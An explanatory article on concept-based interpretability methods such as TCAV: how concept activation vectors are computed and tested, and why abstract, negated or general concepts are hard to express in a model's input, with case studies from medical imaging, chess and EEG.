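# Limits of concept-based explanation: which concepts a model's input can express, and why abstract ones are hard to test

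## What must a user supply to test a model for a concept?

Concept-based explanation methods explain a trained machine-learning model's output through ideas that people already have, such as "striped", "female" or "blue". Researchers developed them mainly for neural networks. A neural network that classifies images uses a very long series of multiplications and additions to turn pixel values into a score for each class, such as zebra, fire engine or apron. Anyone with access to the model can inspect every number along the way, but hardly any of those numbers mean anything to a person. In a January 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Been Kim, then a research scientist at Google Brain, gave the example of a doctor whose software looks for cancer in images of cell specimens. The doctor would like to know whether the software relies on fused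 glands, which doctors themselves look for, or on a bluish tint that many of the images happen to have.

Earlier explanation methods mostly worked with the inputs. A saliency map, for instance, marks each pixel of a picture by how strongly the class score responds to it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that such maps show where in the picture the model is sensitive but not what it is sensitive to. Each map also covers only one picture, so a user who wants to know how the model classifies zebras in general has to look through many maps.

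*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known concept-based method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It gives a score between 0 and 1 for a pair such as "striped" and "zebra". The user must supply a collection of examples, but needs no training in machine learning and does not have to retrain or alter the model. The limits on testing abstract concepts start with the need for examples.

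### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers produced by the layer before it and computes a new list, called its activations. Here f(x) denotes the activations that picture x produces at a chosen layer, and h denotes the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for one class. If that class is zebra, the picture's zebra score is h(f(x)).

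For each picture, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, produces 100,352 numbers, and a layer of a more recent model produces 1,049,600 (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025, *FastCAV*). Each picture can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. TCAV assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that pictures of striped things lie further along the "striped" direction than other pictures do. This assumption has some support from earlier work. Kim and colleagues drew on several studies in which researchers used simple linear classifiers to find meaningful directions among a network's activations.

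The user must choose which layer to test, and the choice can affect the result. Kim and colleagues found that they could separate colours well throughout the network, and that objects and people were easier to separate in the later layers. A TCAV result therefore applies to a particular concept, class and layer, so a careful user repeats the test at several layers.

### From examples to a score

To define "striped", the user collects a concept set, such as photographs of striped objects, and a random set of other photographs. Neither set has to come from the model's training data, and that data doesn't need labels for stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues write in the notes to their public code that a concept like gender requires a few examples of "female" and a few of something that is not female. In the 2017 paper, one test of what a network associates with dumbbells used 30 pictures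 per concept from an image search engine. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested different set sizes on three networks and recommend at least 60 examples per concept.

The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer, then trains a linear classifier to find a flat boundary in activation space between the concept pictures and the random pictures. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector of length one that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the concept side. Averaging the activations of each set and taking the direction from one average to the other gives a similar vector with less computation. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of this method. Their vectors were on average 46 times faster to compute than those from the usual classifier, and pointed in similar directions.

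For example, suppose the layer has only two activations, which average (5, 4) over the striped pictures and (1, 1) over the random ones. The difference between these averages is (4, 3), a vector of length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6).

So far nothing has involved zebras. The next step takes pictures of the class under study and finds out, for each one, whether its zebra score would rise if its activations moved slightly in the striped direction. The gradient of h, written ∇h, lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. Its dot product with the CAV v is the directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

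S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Suppose one zebra picture has the gradient (2, −1). Then S = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, so a small step towards "striped" raises its zebra score. Another picture has the gradient (−1, 1), which gives S = −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, so the same step lowers its zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 8 out of 10 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

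A score of 0.8 means that stripes have a positive effect in 80% of the pictures, not that they account for 80% of the decision. A picture with S = 1.0 counts as much as one with S = 0.001. Scores near 1 indicate a mostly positive influence, scores near 0.5 no consistent influence, and scores near 0 a mostly negative one. However, a concept with no effect at all, whose S is zero in every picture, also scores 0, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) mention in *α-TCAV*.

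Schnoor and colleagues also separate whether the network encodes a concept from whether it uses that concept for the class, two questions that users tend to confuse. If the linear classifier can tell new striped pictures from new random ones, the activations carry information about stripes. But a network can encode a concept that makes no difference to the class, so users need the directional derivatives to test whether it uses the concept.

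Kim and colleagues used this procedure to confirm some expected links in two common image classifiers, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also found a strong, unwelcome link between the concept "female" and the class "apron", although neither network had a class for gender.

### The significance test

Any two sets of images will give some boundary, and so some CAV, even if the "concept" set is itself random. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues have the user keep the concept set but repeatedly draw a new random set, train a new CAV and compute a new TCAV score, typically 500 times in the 2017 paper. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value expected for a direction with no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues also halve the significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction, because they test more than one hypothesis.

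A simplified example uses five runs. Scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.8 and a standard error of about 0.03, so t is roughly 9.5, far above the value of about 3.5 needed for five runs at the halved 5% threshold. Scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard error of about 0.14, so t is only about 0.7, and the user should discard the concept for this class and layer. In one real case, the "dotted" concept scored high for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, but failed the test.

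Current practice differs slightly from the original method. Li's textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* recommends at least 10 random sets and compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which are made by replacing the concept set with a random set. As in the original method, the concept has to behave differently from noise.

Repetition also matters because the score depends on which random pictures are used. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same model and concept set may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, just because the random pictures changed. They prove that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to one over the number of random pictures. The variance of the TCAV score may not shrink in the same way, because S is close to zero for some pictures, and a tiny change in the CAV can flip its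 sign. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise averaging over many random sets of moderate size. Schnoor and colleagues would instead put all the pictures into a single CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one, in which a picture with S near zero counts as about one half. The disagreement matters fairly little to the user, because random pictures are easy to get. Concept pictures are harder to find, and a concept in Broden, a widely used labelled collection, has only about 50 of them on average.

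### What the examples have to get right

The significance test can detect a direction that behaves like noise, but it can't detect a wrong label. The user labels the vector "striped", which is correct only if stripes are what distinguishes the two sets of pictures. If most of the striped objects are red, the vector may also represent red, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. It may do so consistently from one random set to the next.

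The comparison pictures are part of the concept's definition. Kim's lecture slides *Interpretability* (2021) include a case in which the negative pictures had to have a black background because the concept pictures had one. Otherwise, a classifier could separate the two sets by background alone. Nicolson and colleagues call the positive and negative examples together the probe dataset, and they show how much the negative examples matter.

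Nicolson and colleagues studied a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of skin lesions. Experts had labelled the photographs for 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random photographs as the negative set, the linear classifiers were right only 50 to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead used photographs in which the experts had marked the concept as absent, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%. But the vectors for opposite concepts were then often more similar to each other than to any other vector, probably because the opposites shared a negative set. The TCAV scores looked plausible with either negative set, because irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. The researchers still concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores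 for the medical concepts.

These were visible features with expert labels. If a TCAV score can look right even for these features while its vector represents something else, a user testing a photograph classifier for fairness or love has reason to question the example pictures before the statistics.

### "Any concept", and the medium

The user has to be able to express the concept in the medium of the dataset, Kim told Quanta when asked whether there were concepts that would not work. For a model trained on images, she said, "the concept has to be visually expressible". She gave love as an example of a troublesome concept, saying "That's really hard." One of the design goals in the 2017 paper by Kim and colleagues was customisation, defined as "Adapts to any concept (e.g., gender)". Li's chapter goes further and counts even an idea as a possible concept.

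The two statements can be reconciled because "any" removed the dependence on training labels. In *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, the slides of her conference talk on the method, Kim stresses that TCAV works even if nobody tagged the training data with the concept and even if the concept was never an input feature, provided that the network learned about it. The user must still supply inputs. The 2017 paper already defined concepts through "sets of example input data for the ML model under inspection", and these examples are necessary because getting a CAV requires computing f(x), where x must be the kind of input the model accepts. An image classifier accepts an array of pixels, so the user can't supply the word "love" itself. A photograph of the printed word would be a valid input, but it would be an example of lettering rather than love.

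A concept that a user cannot supply for one model may be easy to supply for another. Quanta reports that TCAV also works on models trained on text and on EEG waveforms, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Wenkmann and Garreau applied it to a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, where they could take the concepts "male" and "female" directly from a column of the table. For a model of film reviews, they defined concepts by lists of adjectives.

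Li instead says that TCAV is hard to apply to concepts that are too abstract or general, such as "happiness", because they need more data. If so, happiness might take several thousand pictures where stripes take 60. Kim's answer implies a different obstacle. If no picture expresses love, adding more pictures only gives a more precise estimate of whatever they do have in common. A user with a weak result would need more photographs on Li's account, but a different kind of model on Kim's.

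### Four related tools

Researchers have other ways to look for concepts in a model, and some of them may not need the same supplies.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. The linear classifier used to compute a CAV is one example. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it does not show that the model uses it.

A vision-language model learns from images and text together. CLIP, the standard example, places pictures and sentences in a shared space, where a photograph of a zebra lies close to the sentence "a photo of a zebra". Some researchers have used this shared space to derive CAVs from words, without any concept pictures.

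A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on another network's activations. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use it because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, as directions almost at right angles to each other, which makes single activations hard to interpret. The user has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, rather than naming the features in advance.

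A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built in. Its first part predicts these concepts from the input, and its second part predicts the output from the concepts alone, so a user can correct a predicted concept and see how the output changes. Training requires inputs labeled with the concepts, but the labels aren't needed once the model is in use.

### The argument from missing examples

Kim's remark about love suggests a general argument against testing image models, and others like them, for abstract concepts:

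1. To test a model for a concept, a user needs examples of the concept.
2. The examples have to be in the model's input medium.
3. An abstract concept has no proper examples in a medium such as still images.

It would follow that nobody can test an image model for an abstract concept.

The first two premises are hard to dispute for TCAV as Kim and colleagues designed it, since it computes a CAV from a concept set, which has to pass through the network. They are much weaker as claims about every possible test. Vectors derived from words, and features that an autoencoder finds without anyone supplying examples, give reason to doubt the first premise.

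The third premise is about concepts and pictures, not any algorithm, and the main difficulty is deciding what "proper" means. Pictures related to love are easy to find. A few hundred photographs of couples embracing would probably give a stable CAV and pass the t-test, and Kim and colleagues built a CAV for "CEO", which they described as a more abstract concept. Someone who defends the premise has to explain why the photographs of couples are examples of embracing and not of love, without also ruling out "striped", which can likewise be photographed only by photographing a striped thing. Someone who rejects the premise has to identify what photographs of love have in common in their pixels. Kim made a weaker claim than the premise does. She said love is really hard to express visually, but did not say it is impossible.

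## When is a concept expressible in a model's input?

Kim told Quanta that a concept for an image model has to be "visually expressible", but her own work uses "express" in more than one sense. In the slides of their conference talk, Kim and colleagues ask whether the concepts "human", "glasses" and "paper" mattered when a network recognised a cash machine, and then object that they can't express these concepts as pixels. It is hard to write down which pixel values make up glasses, but glasses are easy to photograph, so TCAV uses example images instead. For love, it is hard even to find example images.

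### Five conditions

Someone who calls a concept expressible in a model's input may mean any of the following:

1. Recognition: people who look at the input agree on whether the concept is present.
2. Information: the input carries information about whether the concept is present.
3. Extraction: a learner with a realistic amount of data and computing power can get at that information.
4. Encoding: a layer of the model under test holds the information in a form that the probe can read.
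5. Use: the model's output depends on the concept.

Stripes meet all five conditions in a good zebra classifier, so testing for stripes doesn't require distinguishing between the conditions. Other concepts can meet one condition without meeting the next.

People can agree that a picture seems to show a concept even when the picture carries no information about whether the concept is really present. Suppose a photographer pairs up actors and tosses a coin to decide whether each pair should gaze at each other or look bored. Viewers will agree on which pairs look in love, but the pictures carry no information about which pairs really are in love, because the coin alone decided how each pair looked.

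An input can contain information that a model can't feasibly extract. For example, an encrypted photograph of a zebra contains all the information in the original, since anyone with the key can restore it. Without the key, its pixels look like noise, and no feasible amount of training would teach a model to find the stripes.

A learner may also be able to extract a concept from the input that a particular model does not encode well. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* gives an example from mammograms. A network trained to predict patients' self-reported race was 86.7% accurate, while race classifiers built on top of networks trained to predict breast density were 73 to 76% accurate. The density networks had lost some of the information about race or had made it harder to extract.

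A model can encode a concept without using it. The worked example for TCAV had a "striped" vector of (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient of a class score is (3, −4) for every picture of that class, the score's sensitivity to stripes is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The layer may separate striped from unstriped pictures perfectly, yet a small step towards "striped" does not change the class score. A model may also use a concept in a form that a linear probe misses, so a failed probe does not prove that the model does not use the concept.

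Recognition can also fail when all the other conditions hold, and the best evidence for this comes from medical images. An exact definition of what it means for an input to carry information helps in judging that evidence.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Let X be the input and C the concept, which is either present or absent. X is only a partial record of the world. A wedding photograph, for instance, records the light that reached a camera in a fraction of a second, but nothing from the years before. Two couples can therefore produce nearly the same picture even if only one couple is in love.

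P(C|X) stands for the probability that the concept is present, given the input. A detector that answers "yes" for a certain input is right with probability P(C|X), and one that answers "no" is right with probability 1 − P(C|X). The best it can do is to choose the likelier answer every time. No detector can therefore have a higher accuracy than the average, over all inputs, of

max(P(C|X), 1 − P(C|X)).

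Suppose we have 1,000 wedding photographs and the label "the couple love each other", which the couples supplied in private. Suppose also that posture is the only evidence of love in the photographs.

| Posture | Photographs | Couples who love each other | Best answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embracing | 400 | 280 (70%) | yes | 280 |
| Side by side | 400 | 200 (50%) | either | 200 |
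| Standing apart | 200 | 20 (10%) | no | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | | 660 |

The ceiling is 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. A large network could do better on these photographs by memorising every couple's answer, but this would not help it with new couples. Li's remedy of more training data would bring a detector closer to 66% but not past it.

A different kind of input can raise the limit on what a model can distinguish. A video of the whole wedding, or the couple's letters, might distinguish couples who look the same in a photograph. More detailed photographs might also help, if facial expressions carry information that posture doesn't.

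The choice of pictures also affects the measured accuracy. If a user discards the 400 side-by-side photographs because they are unclear, the best detector is right for 460 of the remaining 600, or about 77%. The accuracy rises only because the user removed the cases in which love was invisible, and love is no easier to see in wedding photographs generally. A user can easily remove such cases by accident when collecting a tidy concept set.

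### What a layer can add

Even a very deep network can't find anything in the photographs beyond what posture reveals unless it is in the pixels. The network computes its activations only from the pixels, so any detector that reads the activations forms, together with the network, a detector that reads the pixels, and it has the same limit as any other such detector.

Information theory has a general form of this result, the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(C; X) measures how far knowledge of X reduces uncertainty about C. In the wedding example the uncertainty is 1 bit before anyone looks at a photograph, because half of the couples are in love, and about 0.85 bits afterwards. The photograph thus provides about 0.15 bits. If Z is anything computed from X, such as a layer's activations, then

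I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; X).

A layer can lose information, and a layer that turned every input into zeros would lose all of it. It can never add any.

Probes often predict a concept more accurately from a network's later layers than from its input, even though those layers are computed from the input. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) discusses this puzzle using the example of an image whose pixels have been scrambled or encrypted. The scrambled image contains as much information as the original, but people find the original far easier to understand. On this view, a network's layers make information easier to extract with limited computing power.

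Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. They first fix a set V of prediction rules that the reader is allowed to use, for instance all linear classifiers. Each rule f assigns a probability to the concept being present or absent. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(C|X), is the lowest average of −log f(C|X) that any rule in V achieves, and H_V(C) is the lowest average for rules that get no input. The usable information is the difference:

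I_V(X → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|X).

If V contains every possible rule, this equals the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V it can be much less, and computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA. A reader limited to ordinary language-processing rules gets almost no usable information from the encrypted text and a good deal from the decrypted text, even though both texts have the same mutual information with what the reader wants to predict.

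In a smaller example, two lamps are each on or off at random, and the concept is "exactly one lamp is on". The inputs a and b are each 1 if the corresponding lamp is on and 0 if it is off. Together they determine the concept, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear classifier that reads a and b can do no better than assign probability 1/2 to each answer, so its usable information is 0. If a layer adds the product ab as a third input, a linear classifier can compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one lamp is on and 0 otherwise, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a feature is compatible with the data processing inequality because it makes existing information more usable without creating any new information.

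The definition also helps separate extraction from encoding. A concept is extractable if the input holds usable information about it for a large and flexible set of rules, such as the networks one could realistically train. For TCAV's purposes, it is encoded if the activations at the chosen layer hold usable information about it for linear classifiers. A layer may fail this test even if it keeps all the input's information about the concept. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

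### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image networks to identify a patient's race from medical scans, which radiologists have generally believed nobody can do. The labels were patients' self-reported race, and the paper defines race as a social, political and legal construct rather than a biological one. Nothing in a lung makes a patient Black or white in this sense, so race is much further from a visible feature than a concept like "striped" is.

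They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The best possible detector for the wedding photographs would score 0.72. On chest X-rays, the networks scored between 0.97 and 0.99 for patients from the dataset they had trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 for patients from other datasets. Success on new patients shows that the X-rays contain information about the concept and that the networks can extract it.

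Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested whether radiologists could recognise patients' race from chest X-rays. Three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging, did only marginally better than chance on 480 images. On the same images, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. The probe used the activations of CheXzero, a vision-language model for chest X-rays trained without race labels. The comparison is slightly unfair to the radiologists, who had no training for the task, whereas the probe learned from labelled examples. People might learn to see some of what the probe picks up, but at present the model encodes information about race that they don't see.

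Studies differ widely in how strongly they find that diagnostic models encode race. In an earlier version of the 2022 work, *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained one network to detect disease and another to match X-rays from the same patient. They then froze each network and trained only a new final layer to predict race, which gave AUCs of 0.86 and 0.83. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) ran a similar test on a disease classifier and got an AUC of only 0.64. They had trained the classifier with several precautions that earlier studies had found to reduce bias, such as keeping only frontal images and one image per patient. The two studies' results are not directly comparable, but all are above chance, and the gap between them illustrates that encoding is a property of a particular model,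 not of X-rays in general.

Researchers disagree about whether diagnostic models use race. Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that lead to different health outcomes, although their study measured no new differences in diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen object that a model's ability to learn race does not imply that it exploits race. They cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that diagnostic models encoded race about as much as a model trained on everyday photographs, so training for diagnosis had added little, if anything. The best evidence that models can use race comes from brain scans. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) describes classifiers for Alzheimer's disease that researchers trained on deliberately unbalanced datasets, for instance with race unevenly distributed. The classifiers learned to use race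 and sex as shortcuts to the diagnosis. A model can therefore use a concept that doctors do not see in its input, but it is still unsettled whether ordinary diagnostic models do so.

### What the networks pick up

It is also unclear which features of an X-ray reveal a patient's race. Gichoya and colleagues ruled out several simple answers. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still predicted race well after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

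Later studies have found partial answers, many of which involve how hospitals make the images. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded all structure in each image and kept only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. These counts alone gave an AUC of up to 0.77, compared with 0.99 for full images. William Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, traced part of the effect to the technical settings used to take and process the X-rays.

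In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. They applied it to X-rays that a network had confidently classified as coming from white or Asian patients. Many of the differences it described concerned medical procedures, such as how far above the fork of the windpipe a breathing tube ended. These findings are tentative, because the system's top answer was right in only 47% of benchmark cases.

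Studies of other kinds of scan had similar results. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that race classifiers for heart MRI relied mainly on regions outside the heart, and that their accuracy dropped almost to chance when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well but not race, and their limited success with race seemed to come from other known differences between the patient groups.

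Recording habits probably don't fully explain how networks predict race from chest X-rays, because the networks kept most of their accuracy at other hospitals. But these cues still matter when race is used as a concept. P(C|X) depends on the population and on how the hospital records it, so a change of scanner or procedure can alter the ceiling even if the patients stay the same. A vector that separates X-rays by patients' race may also partly encode scanner settings.

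### Chess concepts from a program

Chess avoids this uncertainty because researchers can define the concepts as exact functions of the input. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its network takes in the current position and the seven before it, as a stack of 8 × 8 grids. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to such an input. "Bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on light squares and another on dark squares, and 0 otherwise.

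The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional, hand-written chess program that scores positions for things like king safety, threats and mobility. They added 116 concepts of their own. A computer could then label positions from 100,000 recorded games without anyone looking at them. A strong player can see that a king is in danger, but would be unlikely to work out Stockfish's exact king-safety score by looking at the board.

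Since the position determines the label, P(C|X) is always 0 or 1 and the accuracy ceiling is 100%. Any probe errors must therefore come from extraction or encoding. McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on each of AlphaZero's 20 main layers and, as a control, on the raw input. They could predict many concepts more accurately from the layers than from the input, so the network's computations had made those concepts easier to read. The probes still made errors, so the match between AlphaZero's activations and the human concepts was incomplete.

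The researchers also repeated the probing at many points in training. AlphaZero starts with random parameters, and many concepts became readable at about the same time, early in training. The positions and labels stayed the same, so only the encoding had changed. As with any probe, these results don't show that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves.

Their definition is stricter than the one used for the accuracy ceiling. It counts king safety as expressible but excludes "the player is nervous", because the same position can arise with a calm player. Nervousness may leave some trace in a position, so the wider definition includes it, with a lower accuracy ceiling.

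### Music and EEG

Whether a concept is expressible depends on the input medium. *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier* (Foscarin et al., 2022) applies TCAV to a network that takes in piano rolls, which are grids that mark which notes sound at which time. One example concept is the Alberti bass, an accompaniment that plays the notes of a chord one after another in a repeating pattern. A piano roll shows this pattern completely. A photograph of the pianist would show the pianist's face, which the piano roll leaves out, but almost nothing of the pattern.

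Even when a model's input can express a concept, researchers may not have enough examples of it. According to *ConceptCaps* (2026), a shortage of clean, well-separated concept sets has held back the use of TCAV in music research. More data would help in this case.

People have to compute some concepts from EEG recordings. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*, tested a network that takes in signals from 19 scalp electrodes. They took some of their concepts from events that experts had marked in the recordings. Two of these, both patterns of repeated electrical discharge associated with epilepsy, had high TCAV scores for the class "seizure" at nearly every layer tested.

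Their other concepts combined a region of the brain's surface with a frequency band, such as activity between 8 and 12 Hz in the motor cortex of the right hemisphere. Each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many places, so the researchers used an algorithm to estimate where the activity came from. They then labelled each four-second stretch with the region whose activity departed most from its usual level. They tested these concepts on a version of the network that classifies whether a person is moving, or imagining moving, the left or the right fist. For the left fist, the right motor area had a significantly positive score at all five layers they tested, as expected, since the right side of the brain controls the left hand. The left motor area had negative or insignificant scores, and the primary visual cortex had no significant effect in either hemisphere.

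These labels resemble Stockfish's because an algorithm computed them from recordings, but they differ in two ways. First, the algorithm used the whole session to establish each region's usual level, while the network gets only four seconds, so the ceiling may be below 100%. Second, the label is an estimate of where the activity was. If the estimate is wrong, the vector represents the algorithm's output and not the activity of the motor cortex.

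### Labels from outside the input

In most of these cases, somebody sorted the inputs without seeing the concept in them. The X-ray labels came from patients' own reports, the chess labels from a program and the brain regions from an algorithm. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions another case, in which networks learned to predict from photographs of the retina whether a patient smokes. TCAV works the same way whether a user sorted the inputs by eye or by looking up a record, so a concept that nobody can see in the input can still have a concept set, a vector and a score. The method requires that the pictures carry information about the concept and that the model encodes it, but the concept need not be "visually expressible" in the sense that people can recognise it in a picture.

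This weakens the premise that an abstract concept has no proper examples in still images. A photograph of a couple who love each other is an example of love in a straightforward sense, however they are standing, and a user can identify such photographs by asking the couples. But a vector built from proper examples may still fail to represent the concept. In the wedding example, 56% of the photographs of loving couples show an embrace, against 24% of the others. Posture is the only thing in the pictures that differs between the two sets, so the vector can represent only posture, even though every label is correct.

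Outside labels also require a fact beyond the input that someone can look up. Couples can say whether they love each other, and patients can report their race. To test for equality, a user would first have to decide which fact about a photographed scene makes it a case of equality, and then find out that fact for every picture.

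## Can a picture show absence, generality, relations or causes?

Some concepts are hard to show in a picture even when everything they concern is visible. Anyone can see that a photograph of an empty kennel contains no dog, but it is less clear that the photograph shows "no dog". The difficulty comes from the word "no", and "dog or cat", "any dog", "left of", "because" and "could" raise similar problems. Philosophers debated such cases long before people began testing image classifiers.

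### Negation in a single picture

In November 1914, Wittgenstein concluded in his early notebooks, *Tagebücher 1914-1916*, that we can deny that a picture is correct but cannot negate the picture itself. The negation of the sentence "the dog is indoors" is another sentence, but no painting is the negation of a painting of a dog indoors. A painting of the same dog in the garden comes close, but it shows much more than that the dog is not indoors.

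Tim Crane argued in *Is perception a propositional attitude?* (2009) that pictures and sentences have different kinds of content. A sentence expresses a proposition, something true or false that a person can believe or deny. Crane held that nobody can negate a picture's content without adding a non-pictorial symbol, and concluded that this content is not a proposition.

Alex Grzankowski, in *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, replies that this shows only a limit on what pictures can express. A language without a word for fifteen can't express that there are fifteen coins on the table, but its sentences still express propositions. Someone can also hold up Jacques-Louis David's painting of Napoleon's coronation and say "This is not how it was". The speaker seems to be denying what the painting depicts, so its content must be something people can deny.

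Their point of agreement matters more for testing an image model. Grzankowski grants that depiction alone cannot express a negation. If a picture of a red ball depicted the ball as not green, it would also have to depict it as not blue, not purple and so on without end. Similarly, a picture without unicorns does not depict that there are no unicorns.

The same problem comes up in captions about what is missing. In *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,118 images with such captions, including one of a man using an angle grinder without a face shield. They limited the captions to safety hazards because most true statements about what a scene lacks are trivial, such as that it has no basketball. The missing face shield matters because people expect one there, and that expectation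 is not in the pixels.

Symbols can express negation in a picture, but only to viewers who know the convention. Most people understand a crossed-out cigarette, and Grzankowski imagines a practice of drawing a "~" in the corner of a picture to negate it. A concept set of no-smoking signs, however, would probably give a vector for red circles with a diagonal bar. The sign also means "do not smoke", not "there is no cigarette here", and it can hang in a room where people are smoking. A caption such as "no dog" avoids this ambiguity but, like the printed word "love", would give an image classifier only an example of lettering.

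A photograph can carry information about an absence without depicting it. The probability that a picture contains no dog is one minus the probability that it contains a dog, so the best possible detector is equally accurate for both concepts. People also recognise both equally well, because both require the same judgement. The main risk is in how users word the concept. "No dog visible" is easy to check in a photograph, but "no dog in the room" is not, because a dog may be behind the sofa.

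### What a matched negative set adds

Westerhoff (2005), in *Logical Relations between Pictures*, argues that pictures can be negated and defines negation relative to a collection of pictures. On this account, one or more pictures imply another if they contain all its information. The negation of a picture is the least informative picture that, together with the original, implies every picture in the collection. If the collection contains pictures of a peach, a quince and a raspberry, the negation of the peach picture is the combination of the other two. Westerhoff compares this to asking someone to ignore the men in the foreground of a painting and look at the rest.

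This operation is coherent, but it isn't quite what "no peach" means, because a picture of a quince and a raspberry doesn't rule out a peach just outside the frame. The operation does show that the comparison pictures can supply what a single picture lacks, as they do in TCAV.

If a user has photographs of gardens with a dog and photographs of the same gardens without one, and uses the first group as the concept set, the CAV points towards "dog". Swapping the groups keeps the same boundary but reverses the CAV, so it points towards "no dog". Every conceptual sensitivity S changes sign, so a TCAV score of 0.8 for "dog" becomes 0.2 for "no dog" if no S is zero. The user can therefore test for an absence, but the result adds nothing to an ordinary test for "dog".

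The user does need photographs of dogs, though. If the comparison set is random photographs, of which perhaps 5% contain a dog, the average difference in the number of dogs between the two sets is only a twentieth of what it would be with matched sets, so the vector will mostly reflect other differences.

Matched pictures are hard to find, but they can be made. For a benchmark called NegBench, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, 2025) used an image generator to produce 10,000 pairs of pictures, one with a target object and one without it, and checked them with an object detector. This check is useful because, as *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) reports, image generators often include things they were prompted to leave out.

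### Disjunction and generality

A user can define "dog or cat" with a set that contains some pictures of dogs and some of cats, so no single picture needs to show the "or". However, TCAV can't always distinguish this set from one in which every picture shows both animals. Suppose a layer has one activation for dogs and one for cats, each either 0 or 1. Dog pictures are at (1, 0), cat pictures at (0, 1) and pictures with neither at (0, 0). If the set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, its average minus the average of the pictures with neither is (0.5, 0.5), which gives a CAV of about (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. Pictures with both animals are at (1, 1), and a set of them gives the same CAV.

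A linear classifier can tell "dog or cat" from "dog and cat" by where it places the boundary, but TCAV keeps only the boundary's direction, so it loses this difference. "Exactly one of the two", like the example of the two lamps, gives no useful vector unless an earlier layer has already combined the activations.

In 1710 George Berkeley attacked John Locke's account of general ideas. Locke had described the general idea of a triangle as neither equilateral nor scalene, but all and none of these at once, and Berkeley objected that he could form no such idea. His objection was about ideas in the mind, but it is at least as strong for drawings, since every drawn triangle has particular angles. Berkeley proposed that a particular triangle can stand for all triangles, as long as the reasoning about it uses nothing peculiar to that one.

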